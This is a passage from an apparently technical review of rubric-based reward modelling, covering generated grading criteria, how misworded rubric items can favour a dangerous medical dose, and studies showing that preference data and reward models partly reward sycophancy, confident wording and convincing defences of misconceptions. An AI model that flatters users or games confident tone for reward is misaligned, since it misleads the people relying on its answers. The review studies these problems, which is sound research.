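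The selection step may explain why the generated attributes did no better. An attribute such as "discusses cooking" helps a model predict a response's text but doesn't help it tell a good answer about cooking from a bad one. The researchers also generated attributes only from preferred responses, which contain fewer examples of the faults that lead people to reject an answer. Their approach avoids copying biases in people's choices when discovering attributes, but it also produces some that have little to do with quality.

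### A general factuality score and specific checks

A judge using even a good general attribute must work out what it means for each question. The alternative is to write a rubric for each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues give the example of a 65-kilogram man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours.

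According to the reference answer, the standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents, but correcting the acidosis too quickly is risky, so doctors should start with about 150.

Suppose response A applies the formula, uses the patient's details and recommends all 780 mEq within four hours, with no warning. Response B recommends 150 mEq and explains the danger of correcting too quickly, but leaves out the calculation. A judge that doesn't know the safe dose might give response A a high score on Go and colleagues' factuality item because the response's formula and arithmetic are right.

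The prompt-specific rubric lists what the judge should look for. The table shows its seven checks, paraphrased, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used in training, which were 1.0 for essential checks, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls (likely mistakes).

| Check | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | no | yes |
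| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then the lower dose | 0.7 | no | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Links the base deficit to severe acidosis and caution | 0.3 | no | no |
| Avoids the pitfall of ignoring overcorrection | 0.9 | no | yes |

Of the 5.3 total weight, Response A earns 1.7, a score of 0.32, and B earns 2.6, a score of 0.49. The checks favour the safer response, but by less than a doctor might expect. Under the instructions for writing these rubrics, a response that misses an essential fact or safety check is invalid, yet A still gets about a third of the marks despite recommending five times the safe dose. *V-Rubrics* (2026) addresses this problem in image tasks by letting a confirmed pitfall cancel all other credit, which would reduce A's score to zero.

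The last check also shows how wording can reverse a score. Gunjal and colleagues explain that pitfall items describe good behaviour, so a response earns credit for meeting one. But the published item begins "Does not mention the risks", which describes the fault. A judge that read it literally would mark A as meeting the item and B as failing it. A would then score 0.49 and B 0.32, so training would favour the dangerous answer.

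### How much the criteria and their weights help in training

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write 7 to 20 checks per prompt, guided by a reference answer. In one set of experiments, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with different rewards and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. In every row of the table, the judge gave a single score from 1 to 10.

| Information given to the judge | HealthBench score |
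|---|---|
| Prompt and response only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Checks written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Checks written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Checks written by people | 34.8% |

Checks and reference answers each raised the score by about 8 points when used alone, and using a reference answer to write the checks raised it further. Some of the benefit of prompt-specific rubrics therefore comes from the expert knowledge in the reference answer. Many everyday requests, such as asking for advice on a difficult conversation, have no reference answer.

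The weights mattered less. Training on essential checks alone gave 34.9 percent, compared with 37.2 for the full rubric, so the less important checks seem useful. But removing the labels that marked checks as essential, important or optional raised the score to 38.8, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls didn't help because language models are bad at predicting which mistakes a response will contain. The reversed wording of some pitfalls, like the one in the bicarbonate example, could be another reason. Differences of a point or two may be noise, because apparently near-identical set-ups scored 35.9 in one comparison and 37.2 in the other.

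### Learning to write criteria from preference pairs

Language models can use preference pairs to write criteria when there is no reference answer. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a prompt, two responses and the label for the preferred one. The model writes "hard rules", which the prompt states explicitly, and "principles", which describe broader qualities such as sound reasoning. It then judges the pair using these criteria, and *OpenRubrics* discards any rubric that leads it to choose the non-preferred response.

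One prompt asks for a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs. The judge from OpenRubrics had the limit as a hard rule and chose the response that followed it. Two other judge models chose a longer, more colourful response that broke the limit.

The filter can still pass a rubric made up to fit the label, because the model is shown which response won. If people chose a response for its confident tone, a rubric that rewards confidence would pass as easily as one that rewards accuracy.

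Liu and colleagues used the surviving rubrics to fine-tune two 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, one to write criteria and one to judge with them. Together they averaged 68.5 percent on a set of preference benchmarks. The best comparable model of similar size scored 61.7, and a Qwen3 model that wrote and applied its own criteria without this fine-tuning scored 58.9.

OpenRubrics trains the rubric writer and the judge separately. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains them in turn, using a method called Rubric-ARM. First, the rubric writer is held fixed while the judge learns to use the writer's criteria to pick the preferred response. Then the judge is held fixed, and the writer is rewarded whenever its criteria lead the judge to the preferred response. The writer receives only the prompt,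 so it can't tailor the criteria to a particular response.

The table gives average accuracy on ten tests. The OpenRubrics figure is higher than the one above because it comes from Xu and colleagues' later comparison.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3 8B, writing its own criteria | 58.9% |
| OpenRubrics | 70.1% |
| Rubric-ARM | 74.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger commercial model | 78.5% |

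Training the writer before the judge lowered the average to 72.4 percent, probably because an untrained judge gives the writer unreliable feedback. Rubric-ARM was also more useful than OpenRubrics for training an assistant. When Rubric-ARM chose the preferred responses for one round of preference training, the assistant averaged 51.7 on two chat benchmarks, compared with 48.6 when OpenRubrics chose them and 41.0 before training.

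Rubric-ARM rewards criteria only for reproducing people's choices. If Xu and colleagues had trained it on LMArena's votes, criteria that favour compliance with harmful requests could have earned high rewards.

### Distilling a short general list

*Auto-Rubric* (2025) turns criteria written for individual pairs of responses into a short general list. A language model proposes criteria for a pair, checks whether applying them selects the preferred response, and revises them up to ten times if it doesn't. The method then compares the criteria's embeddings and builds a varied subset by repeatedly choosing the criterion that adds the most new information. It stopped after 70 of the 4,626 available pairs, and a language model organised the resulting criteria into five themes with practical tips.

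The table shows how much each theme contributed, measured by the fall in accuracy when the researchers removed it.

| Theme | Fall in accuracy without it |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 7.09 points |
| Comprehensiveness | 4.78 points |
| Factual accuracy | 4.42 points |
| Strict adherence to instructions | 3.72 points |
| Narrative fidelity | 3.68 points |

Most of these attributes resemble items that Go and colleagues wrote by hand. Searching the data produced clarity, detail and factuality again, which suggests that the hand-written list had already covered many of the main qualities.

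The list raised the accuracy of Qwen3 judges on RewardBench 2 without any training, from 74.37 to 80.91 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 75.55 to 82.27 percent for the 32-billion-parameter one. With criteria picked at random from the same pool, the larger model reached 79.11 percent, so about half of its gain came from having any tested criteria. On RM-Bench, however, the list lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 87.70 to 83.15 percent.

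### Where generated criteria help and where they mislead

Five of the ten tests in Xu and colleagues' comparison measure how well a response follows explicit instructions, which are easy to turn into checks. This may make generated criteria look more useful than they are for ordinary conversation.

The same paper tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as a judge with and without criteria written by GPT-4.1 mini. The criteria raised the judge's accuracy on a test of precise instructions from 13.2 to 42.5 percent but lowered it on RewardBench's easier chat questions from 89.6 to 79.6 percent.

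*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) found a similar problem on three general benchmarks for reward models. A judge model averaged 87.0 percent without a rubric and 78.5 percent with criteria it wrote itself, while Rubric-ARM scored 68.1 percent. The paper attributes the lower scores to mediocre criteria overriding the judge's overall impression, which already works well on these benchmarks. The paper's own learned rubrics scored 87.2 percent, barely above the judge without a rubric, while a reward model that gives a single score reached 90.3 percent.

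Results on harder pairs show how much better the criteria could be. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of responses that are difficult to judge, including many in which the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident. Experts wrote criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses. The table shows how often three judge models chose the better response.

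| Judge model | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The judges could apply good criteria much better than they could write them. The gap was widest on safety, where accuracy with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge and a prompted version of OpenRubrics was 25.3 percent with generated criteria and 91.3 percent with human ones. Zhang and colleagues tested prompted versions of OpenRubrics and Auto-Rubric, so models trained to write criteria might do better.

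In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but doesn't give an interest rate. The human criteria require the response to notice this and ask for the rate. The generated criteria check the arithmetic, so they favour a response that assumes 3 percent over one that asks. Generating more criteria didn't solve this kind of problem. The prompted version of OpenRubrics generated about 15 per prompt but covered fewer than half of the human criteria, and 72.6 percent of those it generated matched no human criterion. *RubricRAG* (2026) likewise found that generated medical criteria had less clinical detail than human ones.

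### Checking and comparing thousands of rubrics

A developer can read Go and colleagues' 13 attributes in a few minutes and notice that the bias item contradicts its scale. Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset has about 155,000 checks for 20,000 prompts. Nobody is likely to read them all, so a reversed pitfall or a wrong dose could remain in the training reward. Developers can inspect a sample, but a mistake that affects only one prompt is easy to miss.

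Scores are also harder to compare across prompts. A score of 0.49 on both the bicarbonate question and a chemistry question doesn't indicate equal quality, because one set of checks may be much stricter than the other. Dividing by the total weight gives every prompt the same score range but doesn't make the checks equally strict. This matters little for training methods that compare only responses to the same prompt, but more for a developer who wants to filter data by a fixed threshold or see whether factuality is falling during training.

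Scoring a few general attributes alongside the specific checks would restore some of this comparability. It might also add the penalties missing from the checklists that Mahmoud and colleagues studied.

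## Which attributes people's overall judgements reflect

A preference model can capture what users value in two senses: it can predict the choices they make, or it can favour the qualities they would endorse after checking the responses. Suppose someone asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. One response gives three or four days. The other gives two weeks, with confident advice on containers and reheating, and the person picks it. If they would have picked the shorter response after looking up the answer, a model that predicts their original choice captures what they value only in the first sense.

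### Features that predict people's choices

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested how well different features predict people's choices between responses in HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each of 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic, funnier or better supported. Each feature counted as +1 if the first response had more of it, −1 if the second did and 0 if they were equal.

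The researchers used a Bayesian logistic regression to combine the features. Unlike Go and colleagues' regression, it produces a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single number.

On held-out pairs, the regression picked the preferred response 71.3 percent of the time, compared with about 72 percent for a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. The test used 1,000 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the two are indistinguishable. On this dataset, a short list of readable features predicted choices about as well as a large network, but Movva and colleagues' results showed that this isn't true for every dataset.

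No single feature had much influence. The strongest raised a response's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. But the effects add up, so a response that led on five features of that strength would win about 77% of the time.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was always among the strongest predictors of people's choices, though authoritative wording sometimes predicted them better when the researchers varied the data or left features out. People were also more likely to choose truthful responses when other features were equal.

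Sharma and colleagues concluded that the data partly rewards sycophancy, or seeking the user's approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a mistake. However, their feature doesn't distinguish agreeing with true beliefs from agreeing with false ones. GPT-4's truthfulness labels must also contain errors, so some of the preference attributed to agreement may be a preference for accuracy in cases where the user was right.

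### Whether preference data rewards flattery

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated warranted from unwarranted agreement with users' claims. They used a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, to assess whether each claim was valid and to rate each response on a seven-level scale from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly endorsing it. They counted agreement as inappropriate when the claim called for correction or qualification.

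The table shows results for HH-RLHF, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). Percentages are shares of all pairs, and the two responses tied in the remaining pairs.

| Dataset | Preferred response agrees more | Preferred response agrees less | Only the preferred response agrees inappropriately | Only the other response agrees inappropriately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
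| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 6.6% | 6.5% |

People tended to prefer the more agreeable response, but often when the user was right. For inappropriate agreement, the gap between preferred and other responses was only about 2 points in the first two datasets and almost zero in the third. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that this weakens the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people like agreement. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had reported that preference datasets reward excessive protection of the user's self-image, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the differences it found as small too.

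Most pairs tie, which makes the gaps look smaller. When exactly one response agreed inappropriately, people chose it 58 percent of the time in HH-RLHF, 55 percent in Chatbot Arena and 50 percent in Community Alignment. The HH-RLHF figure is about as large as the strongest single effect in Sharma and colleagues' regression. It could also be an underestimate, because agreement among three judge models about which responses were inappropriate was only moderate (kappa between 0.39 and 0.52), and random labelling errors pull such figures towards 50 percent. But the comparison doesn't control for other qualities, so people may have chosen the agreeing response because it was friendlier or more detailed.

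People's apparent preference for agreement may partly be a dislike of being wrongly corrected. When only one response in a Chatbot Arena pair inappropriately challenged a valid claim, voters picked the other 74 percent of the time.

The pattern also depends on the topic and the raters. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the preferred response was more agreeable than the other by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but less agreeable by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Preference data therefore rewards flattery only in some datasets and situations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these datasets, but they point out that a dataset full of valid claims could reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreeing is good in general.

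### Errors that overall scores miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, examined which errors affect people's overall ratings. One group of crowdworkers answered yes or no to whether each response contained ten types of error:

- harmful content
- poor grammar or spelling
- acting like a person or offering to do things a chatbot can't do
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
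- ignoring formatting or length requirements
- irrelevant material
- factual errors
- inconsistency with information in the request
- self-contradiction

A separate group rated the same responses from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. The 900 responses were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, written by people or by one of four language models.

The researchers then used a regression to predict the overall ratings from the errors. Each error's weight estimates how far the rating falls when a response contains it. Refusals lowered ratings the most, while factual errors and inconsistency with the request had much smaller effects. Four types of error, including harmful content, had no weight, but they were so rare that this is weak evidence about whether people mind them.

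The regression penalises large weights, which shrinks the weights of rare errors most. This shrinkage can't explain why factuality ranked below refusal, because crowdworkers marked factual errors in about 6 percent of responses and refusals in about 2 percent.

A better explanation is that factual errors are harder to spot than refusals. Crowdworkers' agreement with each other was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement. A low weight for factuality may therefore mean that people missed the errors, not that they didn't care about them.

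The crowdworkers who checked for errors also gave overall ratings, and their ratings were more closely related to almost every type of error than those of people who hadn't checked. Looking for errors seems to make people give them more weight. But some of the difference could arise because a person's general impression of a response influenced both their error checks and their overall rating.

### Off-topic responses and confident wording

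Hosking and colleagues also tested whether people can judge factuality separately from overall quality. They sometimes replaced a response with one the same model had written for a different prompt. A summary of the wrong news story is irrelevant but can still be accurate, and the instructions told crowdworkers to judge facts regardless of the request.

Crowdworkers rightly rated the swapped responses lower for relevance, and their ratings for repetition and refusal did not change. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions. This looks like a halo effect, so a developer can't assume that human factuality ratings measure only factuality.

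In a further experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied how confident the responses sounded by giving the models hidden instructions to answer either with authority or with caution, as if they didn't know the topic well. Crowdworkers looked for errors in 1,500 responses, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table shows how many responses each group marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

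| Style of response | Crowdworkers | Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the confident responses, where the researchers found the most. Judging by their percentages, the researchers checked only about 50 to 60 responses in each style, so the exact error rates are uncertain. But the 22-point gap for confident responses is too large to be due to chance. Cautious responses were shorter and made fewer factual claims, which may be why they contained fewer errors.

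Confident responses also got higher overall ratings, and confidence and quality had a correlation of 0.68. This may be partly because good responses tend to sound confident. Still, a preference model trained on such ratings could learn to reward a confident tone, which makes mistakes harder to notice.

Sharma and colleagues found a related problem with persuasive writing. They collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowdworkers without internet access a response that corrected each one and a response that defended it convincingly. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The preference model used to train Claude 2 chose the convincing defence for 45 percent of the hardest misconceptions. The crowdworkers didn't hold these beliefs themselves, so those who chose the defence must have been persuaded by it rather than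 flattered.

### Newer models and expert raters

The models in these 2023 experiments are long out of date, and most of the raters were crowdworkers. The results of later studies are more mixed.

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a test in which researchers planted one to three errors, such as wrong names or dates, in one of two long responses. When three annotators expressed a preference, they chose the more accurate response 76.83 percent of the time. Ties made up 18 percent of all verdicts, so they picked the accurate response in about 63 percent of all cases. People reward accuracy, but they miss many errors in long responses.

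Citations provide another test, because a response can look well sourced even if its sources don't support what it says. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 12,000 votes by members of the public on models that search the web. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 20,000 votes by researchers on answers to scientific questions. Both added features of the responses to a Bradley-Terry model. In the table, a positive number means responses with more of the feature tended to win.

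| Feature | Search Arena (public) | SciArena (researchers) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations (SciArena also includes contradictory ones) | 0.273 | −0.154 |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

The public rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Researchers penalised bad citations, which suggests that they checked the sources or knew enough to notice a mismatch. Expertise may not be the only reason for the difference, because SciArena also removed most formatting, gave both models the same retrieved papers and trained its first 102 raters for an hour.

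*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons, separating the number of citations in a response from their diversity, which is higher when the response draws evenly on many sources. An increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised the chance of winning by 1.8 points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. When diversity stays the same, extra citations may mostly repeat sources the response has already used, which would explain why researchers didn't value them.

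Hou and colleagues also tested four judge models that couldn't open the sources. All four rewarded diversity 5.2 to 7.5 points more than the researchers did. A judge asked to score how well a response uses evidence may therefore be scoring how the citations look.

Experts don't always give accuracy as their main reason, either. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 preferences from clinicians who asked their own medical questions, but only 153 came with a reason. About a third of those reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. Clinicians may still value accuracy at least as much as detail, because when both responses are accurate they have to choose on some other basis. The stated reasons reflect how the two responses differed, whereas a regression weight estimates how much a difference in accuracy matters.

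These studies suggest that how much raters neglect factuality depends on how easily they can find errors and on whether they have the knowledge, time and sources to look for them.

### What happens to fitted weights

If people overlook factual errors, weights fitted to their choices will undervalue factuality. Suppose one response scores two standard deviations higher on factuality, the other scores two higher on detail, and their other scores are equal. With Go and colleagues' weights for GPT-3.5's scores, the more accurate response has a 48 percent chance of being preferred. Tripling the factuality weight raises this to 66 percent.

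The new weight may be better, but the usual test can't show that. For example, a test might use 100 held-out pairs, including 20 in which one response is more accurate and the other more detailed. If people chose the more detailed response in 12 of those 20 pairs, a model that always favours detail in such pairs matches 12 of their choices, while a model that always favours accuracy matches 8. If the models agree on the other 80 pairs, the model that favours accuracy scores 4 percentage points lower, even if everyone would agree with its choices after checking the facts.

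Once a developer changes weights to correct people's choices, accuracy at predicting those choices is no longer evidence that the weights are right. Whether to make such corrections is partly a question of values, and there is a reasonable case for either policy.

### The case for fitted weights

Miroyan and colleagues point out that only the person who wrote a prompt knows the intention behind it. If a user prefers a short, informal answer, a developer has little basis for saying the user should want a formal one. Fitted weights reflect these preferences, and anyone can test the weights on new data.

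A developer who chooses the weights also has no clear basis for deciding how large they should be. The evidence that people miss factual errors is a reason to raise the factuality weight, but it doesn't show by how much. The developer could ask users how much each attribute matters to them, but their answers may not match how they judge responses.

Rewarding values that sound desirable can also make a model more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring rubrics that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness, and opposite rubrics that suppressed them. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with each rubric. Models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 36.9 percent for those trained to suppress it. The gap was largest,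 at 6 percentage points, for supportiveness, whose rubric penalised responses for challenging the user's position. When the researchers chose 20 values at random, emphasis increased inappropriate agreement for some and reduced it for others. Developers who give more weight to an attribute that sounds desirable need to check what the judge rewards.

### The case for chosen weights

The argument for deferring to users is weaker when they can't see what they are choosing between. In the rice example, the person wanted to know how long the rice would be safe to eat, so their choice of the wrong answer isn't evidence that they value detail over safety. A developer who gives factuality more weight may serve that person's goals better than one who copies their choice.

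*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people may have no real preference between routine responses, and that which quality decides their rating may depend on what they happen to notice. It reports that identical content in one dataset received ratings across the entire scale. Weights fitted to such ratings partly reflect how researchers collected the ratings.

A model fitted to people's choices won't necessarily match their preferences. According to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models favour agreeable responses much as people do, but they favour jargon and vague statements more than people do. A developer who refuses to intervene may therefore be preserving the model's errors as well as respecting users' preferences.

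Sharma and colleagues corrected for sycophancy in the Claude 2 preference model without retraining it. Before the model scored each conversation, they inserted a request for truthful responses and the assistant's promise to provide them at the start. Best-of-n selection with this added text consistently yielded less sycophantic responses than selection without it. The researchers could tell that this was an improvement because they tested it on questions with known answers instead of on people's choices.

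### Choosing a policy for each attribute

Developers can learn some of a rubric's weights from people's choices and set others themselves. Readers can easily see length, tone and formatting, so their choices are good evidence of what they want on those attributes. It is harder for them to tell whether a date is right or a source supports a claim, so there is more reason to set the weights for accuracy and sourcing deliberately. Refusals are also easy to see, but helping a user with something harmful may affect other people. Movva and colleagues overruled LMArena's voters for this reason when they relabelled pairs to make their reward model safer.

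Better data can reduce the need to choose weights by hand. If raters have time, sources and relevant knowledge, a developer can fit weights to their verdicts and test the result on held-out pairs. Zhao and colleagues found that a second researcher agreed with the first 82 percent of the time, and that researchers repeated their own earlier votes 94 percent of the time when they judged again at least two weeks later. Such raters are expensive, and judge models were a poor substitute in 2025, when the best one matched the researchers' votes only 65.1 percent of the time.

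Increasing the factuality weight can also increase the reward for confident wording. If such wording raises the judge model's factuality scores as much as it raised those of Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, tripling the weight will triple that reward. To check for this, a developer can plant the same error in confident and cautious versions of a response and compare how far the factuality scores fall.

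## Whether the attributes people say they value match what they reward

Weights fitted to people's choices can undervalue accuracy, so a developer might instead ask people how much each attribute matters to them. This only makes sense if the priorities people state before rating any responses are related to how they then judge responses. The PRISM dataset lets researchers compare the two for the same people.

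### Stated priorities and later reasons

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024), about 1,500 people from 75 countries used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how important various attributes of AI responses were to them. Most then held about six conversations with AI models, some on a subject of their choice and others about their values or a controversial topic. At the start of each conversation, up to four of 21 models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated every answer from "terrible" to "perfect". After the conversation, participants rated their favourite of the opening answers on seven of the attributes and said how much each attribute had influenced their choice.

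The stated priorities correlated only weakly with these later reasons. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people may find it hard to describe their preferences in the abstract, or may give the answers they think researchers want. The conversations could also explain the mismatch. Someone who cares about safety may never raise a topic where safety matters, or may find all four answers equally safe and choose on some other basis. In line with this, people's ratings of an answer's safety did not predict well whether they gave safety as a reason for choosing it. For the other attributes, the two were closely related.

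In a free-text box, 332 participants also described things they wanted that the sliders left out, including short answers and an AI that admits when it doesn't know something. Some wanted it to sound more human and others less.

### Three ways to measure an attribute

Reasons are self-reports too, so they can't establish what people reward. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared stated priorities with ratings, using 29,347 first answers rated by 1,396 participants. Most people rated nearly every attribute as important, so the researchers converted the slider scores to relative priorities by subtracting each person's average and dividing by that person's standard deviation. They compared only answers to the same prompt, which removes the effects of the question and of how generously each person rates.

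If stated priorities match behaviour, people who give an attribute a higher priority should reward it more. To test this, the researchers needed to measure how much of each attribute an answer had. They first chose one simple text feature per attribute:

| Attribute | Average importance | Text feature | Link to people's perceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 89.6 | similarity in meaning to the prompt | 0.01 |
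| Factuality | 88.7 | numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.01 |
| Fluency | 86.8 | no cut-off endings, repetition or invented dialogue | 0.09 |
| Safety | 80.5 | phrases such as "be careful" | −0.01 |
| Range of viewpoints | 76.0 | phrases such as "on the other hand" | 0.08 |
| Creativity | 69.8 | variety of vocabulary | 0.01 |
| Reflecting the user's values | 54.2 | similarity to the user's self-description | 0.02 |

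The last column shows how closely each feature followed participants' own ratings of the attribute, after controlling for other features. Most of the features are crude. For example, an answer full of invented dates would score well on the factuality feature, which had almost no relation to whether people found an answer factual.

With these features, stated priorities barely predicted what people rewarded. When a person's relative priority for an attribute was one standard deviation higher, they rewarded a one-standard-deviation increase in the matching feature with an average of 0.09 more rating points (standard error 0.08). The clearest exception was helpfulness. People who rated it as more important gave more weight to relevance, but the result was statistically significant only for absolute importance, not for relative priorities.

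The second measure combined 12 text features, weighted by how well they predicted people's perceptions of each attribute. On this measure, stated priorities had an average effect of 0.42 points.

The third measure used other people's perceptions of the model that wrote the answer. If participants tended to find a model's answers factual, for example, all its answers got a high factuality score. Chen and colleagues calculated these scores from a random half of the participants and applied them to the other half, so they never used a person's own perceptions to predict that person's ratings. On this measure, people who gave an attribute a higher priority did tend to favour models that others saw as strong on it. The average effect was 0.93 points, with a standard error of 0.23.

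Two checks suggest that this effect is specific to the attribute people prioritize and doesn't simply reflect a taste for good models. The checks were needed because scores on the seven attributes had an average correlation of 0.92 across the 21 models. When the researchers removed the quality common to all seven attributes, a smaller effect of 0.29 points remained. When they paired each priority with the wrong attribute, such as safety with creativity, the effect averaged −0.06.

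The contrast between the first and third measures doesn't prove that people know what they value. Averaging many people's perceptions removes noise that remains in a score for a single answer, and this alone could make the third measure work better. The effect is also small compared with the 52-point range of ratings in a typical conversation. And because the third measure scores models, it can't show whether people who value factuality reward true answers or just models that sound factual. The second is plausible because Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers noticed the fewest errors in confident answers.

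Participants' reasons similarly followed their perceptions. When someone rated their chosen answer highly for creativity, they tended to give creativity as a reason, while ratings on other attributes made little difference. The measured text features barely predicted the reasons. However, people gave both sets of ratings at the same time, so they may have adjusted their reasons to fit a choice they had already made.

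### Length, formatting and refusals

The survey questions didn't cover some of the strongest predictors of ratings. The table shows the change in rating, in points, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature, holding the other features, the model and the answer's position on the screen constant.

| Feature | On the survey? | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Length | no | +5.56 |
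| Relevance to the prompt | yes, as helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | no | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | no | +1.93 |
| Coherence | yes, as fluency | +1.58 |
| Cautious phrases | yes, as safety | +0.05 |

People may have rewarded longer answers because those answers contained more useful information. Participants rated longer answers as more factual and covering more viewpoints. Length also mattered more when the topic was controversial or the prompt was long, when a good answer may need more words. Later in each conversation, participants compared two answers from the same model and still tended to prefer the longer one, though the effect fell to 1.84 points.

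These results may not apply to current assistants. The models date from 2023 and were told to use no more than 50 words, and half of the answers had 57 words or fewer. Almost 13 percent stopped mid-sentence because they reached a length limit. People who prefer 80 words to 40 may not prefer 800 to 400. The data are also correlational, because nobody varied an answer's length while keeping its content the same. Even with all 12 features, the model and the position included, the analysis explained only about a quarter of the variation in ratings within a conversation.

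Participants' comments about their conversations were a better guide to how much they rewarded length. Chen and colleagues used keyword rules to find comments asking for shorter or longer answers. People who asked for shorter answers more often in their other conversations rewarded length less, by 0.78 points for each standard deviation increase in this tendency. The link was almost as strong when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations, so people's comments could predict what they would reward later.

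Relative priorities added no detectable information about length. This isn't surprising, because someone who ranks factuality first might want either a one-line fact or a page of evidence.

A comment asking for shorter answers did not predict how much weight length carried in that conversation, possibly because people complain about length after choosing a long answer for its other qualities. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the rules found only about a fifth of the requests that a human coder would have found. Still, a developer who wants to know how long answers should be would probably learn more from asking people directly about length than from a slider for helpfulness.

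### Why personal weights helped so little

People differed in how much they rewarded length. The average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people, both measured in standard deviations of a person's own ratings. If the weights are normally distributed, about 9 percent of people would prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal answers. People also showed stable differences in how they responded to refusals, coherence, lists and dense information.

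These weights are hard to estimate for one person. Half of the participants had six or fewer conversations, and the weight on length varied as much between one person's conversations as it did between people. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from two random halves of that person's conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02.

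The differences between people could still be real. The researchers simulated people with real differences of the estimated size, and the correlation for length was still only 0.04. By the standard formula for how reliability grows with more data, two histories from the same person would each need about 60 conversations for their length weights to correlate at 0.5.

The researchers then tested whether personal information helped predict which of two answers a person would rate higher. A model that used the same weights for everyone was right 65.8 percent of the time.

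| Change to the shared model | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add the person's comments on length and formatting | +0.13 points |
| Add the person's past ratings of each model | +0.13 points |
| Add stated priorities, using others' perceptions of the models | +0.02 points |
| Add personal weights on text features | −0.02 points |
| Add stated priorities, using text features | −0.23 points |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 points |
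| Use a better shared model with no personal information | +1.11 points |

A gain of 0.13 percentage points is about one extra correct prediction in 770 pairs. Of the personal additions, only the comments produced a gain clearly above zero, and that result isn't corrected for multiple comparisons. The better shared model gained about one extra correct prediction in 90 pairs.

That model learned directly from pairs of answers and combined many small decision trees, so it could represent nonlinear effects and interactions between attributes. A weighted sum trained on the same pairs gained only 0.35 points. On this dataset, allowing attributes to interact was therefore more useful than fitting separate weights for each person.

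Personal weights slightly improved predictions of people's ratings, but not of which answer they preferred. The parameters for each judge in LLM-Rubric may help in a similar way.

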